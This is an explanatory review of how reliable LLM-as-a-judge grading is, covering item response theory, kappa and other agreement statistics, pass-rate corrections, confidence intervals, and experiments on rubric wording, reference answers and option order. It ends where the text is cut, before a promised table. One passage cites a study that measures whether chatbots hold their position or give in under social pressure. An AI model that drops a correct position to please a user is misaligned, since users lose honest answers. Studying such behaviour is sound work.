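Small changes to a judge's prompt can also change its scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) study this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the pieces of work take the place of the pupils, and different wordings of the judge's prompt that of the questions.

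Seven judges graded summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and images. Each used the original prompt and three altered versions, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The researchers then fitted this model:

probability of a score of k or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (q − b)))

The estimated quality of the work, q, is the same for all four prompts. The threshold b is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of at least k, and a measures how sharply the judge's scores change around that threshold. Each prompt has its own a and thresholds, so the statistical model can separate the effect of the wording from the quality of the work.

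Choi and colleagues calculate two figures from the fitted model. For consistency, they take all the answers that got the same score and measure how much their estimated quality varies. They repeat this for each prompt and divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. Anything up to 0.10 counts as acceptable, though 0.05 doesn't mean that 5 percent of the scores changed. The other figure is reliability, which should be at least 0.70:

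reliability = variance of the estimated qualities ÷ (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates)

A judge can do well on one and badly on the other:

| Work and criterion | Judge | Consistency figure (lower is better) | Reliability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, relevance | GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, fluency | GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Dialogue, understandability | Qwen3-30B | 0.03 | 0.53 |
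| Edited images, perceptual quality | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.14 | 0.93 |

None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. All seven had low reliability on understandability, which they scored as yes or no.

More detailed instructions mostly made the judges less sensitive to wording. When GPT-4o graded the naturalness of dialogue, its consistency figure (lower means less sensitive) fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 with step-by-step reasoning as well. But adding the reasoning step raised GPT-4o-mini's figure on the same criterion from 0.21 to 0.47. Each figure comes from only four prompts, so some of these changes may be noise.

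The number of points on the scale mainly affected reliability. For naturalness, the seven judges' reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. Reliability did not improve further on a seven-point scale, where it ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

A judge can be reliable in this sense without being valid. If it responds to something other than quality in the same way under all four prompts, the statistical model will treat that as quality. The image judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, yet their scores barely correlated with people's. On the language tasks, Choi and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

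### Comparing verdicts with an expert's

Suppose a judge and an expert each give 100 verdicts on the same Moon explanations:

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Judge: not met | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of identical verdicts, here 0.80. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always said "met" would get 0.65.

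Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. If the judge and the expert kept their totals but handed out their verdicts at random, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 57.5 percent of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the two actually cover:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight, however rare it is. For one category, F1 is twice the number of verdicts the judge and expert share, divided by the sum of their totals for that category. That gives 120/140 = 0.86 for "met" and 40/60 = 0.67 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76.

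The judge passes 75 percent of the criteria and the expert 65 percent, but agreement, kappa and macro-F1 don't show that the judge is lenient. If the 15 and the 5 in the table were swapped, the judge would be too strict by the same amount, and all three statistics would stay the same. Evaluators should therefore publish the table itself, or at least both pass rates.

The figures also depend on how good the answers are. If the judge keeps the same error rates but grades a stronger set, 95 percent of which the expert passes, raw agreement rises to 0.91, while kappa falls to 0.33 and macro-F1 to 0.66. To avoid this problem, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's sensitivity (the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that it matches, 60/65 = 0.92) and its specificity (the same for "not met", 20/35 = 0.57). The average is 0.75 for both sets, but it doesn't show the judge's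 main weakness, which is that it passes 43 percent of what should fail.

For ordered levels, quadratic-weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level disagreement is penalised four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but works with any number of raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. Alpha is also 0.53 on the 100 verdicts above. Rank correlation measures only whether the judge and the expert rank the work in the same order.

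These statistics can differ greatly on the same scores. For example, an expert might sort 100 essays into five levels, with 20 at each, and the judge might score every essay one level higher than the expert did, except those already at the top.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared penalties | 0.78 |
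| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation | 0.97 |

This judge can rank the essays, although it can't separate the top two levels. If the pass mark were level 4, it would pass 20 essays that should fail. The first three statistics have the opposite weakness, since they treat an error of one level as no better than an error of four.

Alpha can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the scores are the same. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined programmers' notes on why they had changed some code. On notes that six people had scored identically, five newer judges had alphas between −0.33 and 0.30. The researchers attribute these low values to the lopsided distribution of scores.

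### Correcting a pass rate

If the judge's error rates are known, so is the effect they have on its pass rate. The judge passes most of the work that should pass and some of the work that shouldn't:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

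If the judge passes 80 percent of the criteria on a new system's Moon explanations, the corrected pass rate is (0.80 + 0.571 − 1) ÷ (0.923 + 0.571 − 1), or about 75 percent.

With this judge, a system that met no criteria would score 43 percent, and one that met them all would score 92. Scores can therefore span only 49 points, so a true difference of 10 points between two systems appears as about 5. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 85 percent and too low when it is above.

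This matters when evaluators choose a strict judge to avoid inflated scores. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5.1 the main judge in *ClinConsensus*, a test of Chinese medical advice, partly because it passed fewer criteria than their other judge and so, they expected, would give conservative scores. A stricter judge gives lower scores than a laxer one, but its scores can still be too high if it wrongly passes more criteria than it wrongly fails.

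The correction assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to the new system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that if this assumption holds, the correction works even when the new system is much better or worse than the one the experts graded. They consider the assumption reasonable when the judge and its prompt stay the same. But the error rates can still change, because some systems' mistakes are harder to spot. If the new system's wrong explanations were more convincing and the judge's specificity fell from 57 to 40 percent, an observed rate of 80 percent would mean a true rate of 62 percent. A new rubric can also change the error rates, because a judge that counts words well may still fail to notice that an explanation gives the wrong cause.

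*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but Mistral Large, the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The correction made the error larger, and the interval still excluded the correct ranking.

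Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which was a warning sign. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. However, similar values of J don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the two models' values were close enough that the difference could have been chance, yet the shared correction placed Gemma 8.9 points behind, with high confidence, when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

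### How wide the confidence interval should be

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which answers the judge graded. With 1,000 verdicts on the new system, it would run from about 77.5 to 82.5 percent and exclude the corrected rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

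Their own interval adds the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, the variance is:

[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of verdicts on the new system, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of expert "not met" and "met" verdicts, 35 and 65 in the Moon example. With the adjustments, the interval for the new system is about 62 to 91 percent. Grading more of the system's answers hardly narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 expert verdicts. Those verdicts may also give less information than 100 independent ones if they cover five criteria on each of 20 explanations. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) accounts for this kind of grouping in one of its scores by resampling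 whole submissions to calculate the interval.

It may be better to have the expert grade the new system. A hundred expert verdicts on its answers would alone give an interval of about 8.5 points either side of 75 percent. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. In every case, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise result than using them to correct the judge. On another set of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that correcting the judge gave the more precise result.

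Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. The judge grades all of the new system's answers, the expert grades a random sample of them, and the average difference between their grades on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall average. If the judge passes 80 percent of all the answers, and on the sample the judge passes 82 percent and the expert 76 percent, the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74 percent. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the expert's poorly.

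*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these methods over 1,000 random splits of its data. With some judges, the uncorrected interval never contained the true value, while the interval corrected with sensitivity and specificity always did but was 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction-powered intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. In the biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low.

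### When experts legitimately disagree

All of these corrections treat the expert's verdict as the truth, but two teachers could reasonably disagree about whether "orbit" is an unexplained technical term for a 12-year-old. The same judge may then look lenient compared with one teacher and strict compared with the other.

Forcing experts to choose one verdict hides this kind of ambiguity. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. Suppose the teachers and the judge all think either verdict on "orbit" is defensible, but when forced to choose, the teachers say "not met" and the judge says "met". Measured agreement is zero, although they see the case the same way. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen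 by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by taking such ambiguity into account.

Many studies compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to decide whether chatbots held their position or gave in. On 30 cases, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.395 with each other, while the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous borderline cases, which is plausible because the judge seldom confused a chatbot that held firm with one that gave in completely. But 30 cases is a small sample, and a low kappa between people may also mean that the rubric needs clearer wording.

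A judge's agreement with experts should also be compared with human agreement measured the same way. The median of several experts' scores contains less random error than one expert's score, so a judge compared with the median has an easier target than two experts compared with each other. He and colleagues make the comparison fairer by removing one expert at a time and comparing that person with the median of the rest. On code-change notes that people disagreed about, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median. The human raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another, but a single human compared with the median of the others reached 0.57, and the difference between that and GPT-4's score was not statistically significant.

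*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports enough to avoid this problem. Its judges' kappas were 0.77 to 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts, and 0.66 to 0.88 with each expert separately. The second range is fairer to compare with the agreement between pairs of experts, which was 0.62 to 0.91.

Selecting the most disputed cases also makes a judge look better than it is compared with human raters. When researchers pick code summaries that three raters all scored differently, human agreement on them is bound to be low. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so they aren't affected in the same way. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the humans by 0.43 on how well these summaries covered the code. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries. That rater appeared to beat the others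 by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python.

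## Experiments that add or remove parts of the judge's instructions

Agreement statistics show how well a judge does, but not which parts of its prompt matter. To find that out, researchers change one part of the instructions, keep the judge and the work being graded the same, and compare the scores. Removing the criteria makes scores less valid, but often no less consistent.

### Removing the criteria or the reference answer

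Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed the criteria, the reference answer or both from the judge's prompt. Their main test set, BiGGen-Bench, has hand-written criteria and covers nine kinds of task, such as reasoning and tool use. The full prompt contained the task, the answer to be graded, a reference answer worth 5 points, the quality to grade and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 models that are well behind current ones. Each graded every answer five times, and the researchers compared the average with human scores. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

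| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, repeatability | Llama, correlation with people | Llama, repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| No reference | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Without criteria in its instructions, GPT-4o gave scores that were just as repeatable but agreed less with people's scores. It was consistently applying a different standard from the one in the rubric. Checking only repeatability therefore wouldn't reveal that the criteria were missing.

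The criteria and the reference can partly substitute for each other, probably because a good reference answer gives some idea of the criteria, and detailed criteria give some idea of a good answer. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments by 0.075, and removing the reference lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, well above the sum of the two. The criteria mattered more than the reference for both judges, but the reference mattered more in Prometheus's training experiments.

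Criteria can also make a judge more consistent when they settle a question it would otherwise decide differently each time. A second test set includes biased answers, which the criteria encouraged the judge to score low. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's repeatability from 0.865 to 0.839 and Llama's from 0.768 to 0.725.

Yamauchi and colleagues also compared ways of getting a score from the same prompt. With randomness turned off, GPT-4o gives the same score every time, but this method had the lowest correlation with human scores, 0.635. Taking the majority or the median of five random samples gave about 0.65. Taking the mean, which can fall between whole scores like G-Eval's weighted average, gave 0.666. These differences are small.

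When the prompt included both criteria and a reference, writing out reasoning before the score barely changed the correlation (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without). When the prompt included neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. With a good rubric, then, written feedback from this kind of judge is useful mainly to people who will read it.

### How much detail the criteria need

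Describing all five levels of every criterion takes time, and the middle descriptions may add little. When Yamauchi and colleagues described only scores 1 and 5, the judge agreed with people slightly more than when they described all five. But without the middle descriptions, a reader can't look up why an answer got a 3 rather than a 4.

An older study went further and asked whether the judge needs descriptions at all. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, used 34 criteria from eight sets of human-graded work and gave the judges no reference answers. One prompt asked only about quality in general, the next named the criterion, and the third also defined it and described the scores. These are the correlations with human scores:

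| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Naming the criterion gave GPT-4 Turbo nearly all the benefit of the full rubric. Yamauchi and colleagues' version without criteria removed the name of the quality as well as the descriptions, so it is closer to the "general quality" prompt here. That would explain why their result seems to contradict this one. GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.055 between the "general quality" prompt and the full rubric, which isn't far from the 0.075 that GPT-4o lost.

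The kind of criterion also matters. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric added 0.056 and 0.067 on two sets of stories but nothing on a set of general knowledge and problem-solving tasks. One of the story criteria is "logicality", which the rubric defines as how closely the story follows common sense. A judge given only the name might have looked for valid arguments instead, whereas "fluency" needs less explanation.

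Murugadoss and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each word of a text and requires no instructions. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. Some of the agreement between judges and people may therefore come from judges favoring text that resembles their training data, rather than from following the rubric.

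Criteria and source documents help a judge in different ways. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 166 answers that were supposed to rest on supplied passages. Showing the judge the passages raised the share of errors it found by an average of 32 percentage points. Spelling out the requirements didn't help the judge find more errors, but removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the prediction they had made beforehand failed.

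They also numbered the sentences of the passages and made the judge cite one for every error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors the judge found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The output was also easier to interpret, because readers could check each reported error against the cited sentence.

### Graded examples, shuffling and repeated judges

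Rao and Callison-Burch tested several of Autorubric's optional features on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each, for 480 verdicts. The default set-up gives the judge three graded examples and shuffles the order of the answer options. The table shows the judge's accuracy with the default set-up and how many percentage points each change added or removed.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
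|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the default set-up | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without graded examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| With several runs of the same judge combined | +0.9 to +1.1 | −4.1 to −2.0 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

No feature helped all three judges. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain many of these differences. Without the examples, Gemini gave three fewer correct verdicts out of 480. Llama's verdicts had a kappa of about zero, so its gains are weak evidence about the features. The choice of judge mattered far more than any feature. A panel of all three judges was 57.1 percent accurate, worse than Gemini alone.

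The labels are another weakness, since a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels. A second round of annotation covered only 50 of the original 100 conversations, with an average kappa of 0.69.

Graded examples did better on real student work. On the chemistry test set, which teaching assistants had graded, five examples raised Gemini's accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. Of the 819 verdicts, the examples corrected 54 and made 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model trained on graded answers from the same course reached 86.8 percent, so five examples don't replace a large set of them.

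### One criterion at a time or all at once

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a later paper by Autorubric's developers, compared Autorubric's separate call for each verdict with a single call for the whole rubric. Three judges from 2026 gave 5,003 verdicts both ways on nine sets of human-labeled work, including chemistry answers, essays by English learners and chatbot replies. Separate grading took 5,003 calls, compared with 1,021 for joint grading.

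| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with joint grading, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same, leaving out the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differ between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Cost of separate grading | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Cost of joint grading | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |

The overall gains for Luna and Gemini come from the learner essays, where joint grading made each about 6 points more accurate. All the judges graded these essays more harshly than people did. Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low with separate grading and 1.05 with joint grading, so joint grading may have made it more accurate simply by making it less severe. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2 to 30.6 percent on syntax but fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent on cohesion. Joint grading also lowered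 Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on a set of long answers and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of chatbot replies. The other differences could be due to chance.

Methods with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Luna changed almost a quarter of its verdicts when the method changed. Some of that is randomness, because repeating identical joint prompts on a tenth of the work changed 13.8 percent of its verdicts there. On that tenth, switching methods changed more verdicts than repeating the prompt did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The eight days between the two methods' main runs may also have contributed. A benchmark that publishes only averages may lose little by grading jointly, but a student who gets feedback on each criterion could be told to fix different things depending on the method.

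Grading each criterion separately takes almost five times as many calls as grading them together but costs only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanation the judge writes for each criterion, which both methods require. Some providers also charge less for opening text that many prompts share.

### How one verdict influences another

When a language model judges several criteria in one output, its context for each verdict includes the other criteria and any verdicts it has already given. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests how this affects four open models by comparing their verdicts when criteria are judged together and separately, changing the order of the criteria, and adding criteria from other conversations.

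On medical conversations, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave a criterion the same verdict 88.7 percent of the time whether it judged the criteria jointly or separately, but all its verdicts matched in only 36 percent of conversations. Occasional mismatches add up, since ten independent verdicts that each have an 88.7 percent chance of matching would all match only 30 percent of the time. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between the model's joint and separate scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

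One example shows that grading criteria together can move their scores in opposite directions. A model filled in a blank about business ethics plausibly but imprecisely, without citing a source. When Qwen3-14B graded each criterion separately, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality, noting that the idea was accurate but had no citation. When it graded the criteria together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality, and wrote that there was no factual evidence at all. So the criteria's influence on each other isn't always a halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression pulls every score the same way.

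The researchers trained the models to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones. On the science questions, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B's verdicts all matched rose from 22 to 59 percent. But this makes the judge more valid only if the separate verdicts are better, which isn't clear. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3 percent of medical verdicts when grading jointly and 72.9 percent when grading separately. Training lowered the agreement for joint grading to 73.1 percent. The result shows that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, although GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, and the larger models' agreement with it hardly changed.

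Some influence between criteria may be useful. A judge that sees all five Moon criteria together might notice that the shadow answer contradicts its own opening sentence, and withhold the 4 points for that sentence. The total would fall from 2 to −2, or 0 after clipping. That might be the fairer score, but a reader could no longer explain the first verdict from the first criterion alone.

It is also hard to say whether judges are more prone to halo effects than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares twelve judges with human essay graders. In its planned analysis, the judges showed more halo than the less affected group of human graders. In another analysis, which estimated the judges' and humans' scoring habits together, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human graders on either set of essays. The paper concludes that halo figures, including those from its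 own planned analysis, can't be compared across studies that use different methods.

### Right, wrong and missing reference answers

A reference answer helps most when the judge couldn't have answered the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial analysts mark 1,200 model answers to maths, reasoning and finance questions as correct or incorrect. Then they asked judges to do the same with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with one written or corrected by a person. The table shows agreement with the analysts, where higher is better:

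| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

These judges did badly on the questions they couldn't answer, which an overall average would hide. Those are often the questions where accurate grading matters most in a benchmark. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more when given good human references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. However, the analysts also saw the same human references when they graded, which probably inflates the figures in the last column somewhat.

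Having the judge solve the task first is an alternative that requires fewer resources. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this helps judges catch wrong answers when their own answer is right. When it is wrong, they grade less accurately and may reject correct work.

Published reference answers can also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

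Judge models differ in how closely they follow a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference anyway, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the wrong reference. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. Most often, judges erred by rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched what the judge would have answered on its own. Adding step-by-step reasoning, examples or more detailed instructions to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

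Whether a judge is wrong to ignore the reference depends on why the two disagree. If a fact has changed since the judge's training, the judge should follow the reference. But if the reference for the Moon task gave the shadow theory, a judge that ignored it would disobey its instructions but protect the child from a false explanation. A judge that follows the reference, like GPT-5, is more predictable, but mistakes in the references make its scores wrong, so someone has to check the references first.

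### How a reference can penalise a good answer

A correct reference can still hurt evaluation when a task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in summaries of news articles, varying whether it saw the article and whether it saw a good summary written by a person. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.5.

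| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Adding the reference summary undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated any fact missing from the reference as unsupported, even when it was in the article. The judge may have done this because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article, but the researchers didn't test this explanation directly. Two further runs gave nearly the same results, though all the runs used the same judge and the same set of summaries.

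An explanation of the Moon could suffer in the same way if it added that a full Moon rises around sunset, which is true and helpful but not in the reference.

On questions with a single correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without any support, 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with only the reference answer. The reference answer helped partly because correct answers to such questions repeat it, which makes them easy to recognise.

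The instructions can also tell the judge how to use the reference. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared three main ways to decide whether a reference fully supports an answer. The judge could check each claim in the answer against the reference, check whether the answer covers each claim in the reference, or apply a general rubric without listing claims. On questions that required all of several correct answers, GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of incomplete answers when it checked the answer's claims, 87 percent when it checked coverage of the reference's claims, and about 47 percent when it applied the general rubric.

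The first method fails here because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. If a Moon explanation said only that the Sun always lights half the Moon, each of its claims would pass. A judge working through the reference would notice that the explanation never mentions the Moon's movement around the Earth. The second method used about 28 percent more text than the general rubric, and its prompt didn't cover claims that were missing from the reference.

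These results depend on a strict definition of completeness. Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the correct ones, and used exact copies of the reference as the complete answers. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand to a looser standard. Every judge agreed with those labels slightly better when it checked the answer's own claims than when it used the general rubric. So the rubric's author has to decide whether leaving something out is a fault before choosing how the judge should use the reference.

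## Experiments that change order, scale or model while the work stays the same

Listing a rubric's levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 gives the judge no new information about the work it is grading. If the score changes anyway, it partly reflects how the rubric was presented. Researchers can run this kind of test without knowing the right score.

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave four judges the same prompts ten times with randomness turned off. On one set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10 percent. An effect of order or scale means little unless it is larger than the judge's flip rate on repeated prompts.

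### The order of the levels

A judge that picks one of five described levels is answering a multiple-choice question, so it may favour an option because of its place in the list. In a list that runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last place looks the same as a preference for high scores. To separate the two, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, showed the judge each piece of work ten times, with the levels in these orders:

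| Direction | Orders |
|---|---|
| Ascending | 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234 |
| Descending | 54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432 |

Every level appears exactly twice in every place. A judge that always thinks an explanation deserves a 2 will therefore choose each place twice, or 20 percent of the time. If its choices over many pieces of work depart from 20 percent, the place itself is influencing it. These are the results for six open models on news summaries:

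| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

All six judge models received the same prompts, so the preference for a position in the list comes from the model, and no single order avoids bias in every judge. When scores are listed in the usual order from 1 to 5, Gemma-3-27B should lean towards high scores and GPT-OSS-20B towards low ones.

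For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Yes-or-no criteria, which have two levels, are therefore affected too, and this is a reason for Autorubric to shuffle its answer options. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, and writing the levels as prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked examples as reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

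Averaging repeated gradings can't remove a bias, but changing the order each time turns this particular bias into variation that does average out. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in correlation with human scores, from one fixed order to all ten balanced orders, each cheaper method achieved:

| Method | Gradings | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The usual order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
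| Different orders | 3 | 70% |
| Different orders | 5 | 87% |

Random orders worked about as well as the balanced ones, so three to five random orders give most of the benefit. The benefit depends on the judge. Compared with ten gradings in the usual order, balanced orders raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human scores of summaries by 0.083, but made no detectable difference for Gemma-3-12B on stories.

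Order can also change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, by their average score over the ten balanced orders and by their average score over ten gradings in the usual order. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, depending on the judge and the test set. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no preference for any position, changed its top answer on 21 to 38 percent. Some of these changes may come from ties, because a judge that gives nearly the same whole number every time will often give two answers the same average, and averaging over different orders can separate them.

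### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order matters too. Xu and colleagues rotated six criteria for stories and four for summaries in the same way. In 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended on the criterion's position in the list. For most judges, the average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The largest gap was 0.80, from Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. The same judge's engagement scores for stories were about half a point above their average when that criterion came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth.

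Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem, although the order of the levels within each criterion can still matter. When one call grades all the criteria, whoever writes the rubric has to vary their order or accept that it affects the scores.

### What the levels are called

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the names of the levels as well as their order. Their starting point was a list from 1 to 5 with no reference answer. The table shows how many scores each change altered on BiGGen-Bench, and how well the new scores correlated with people's:

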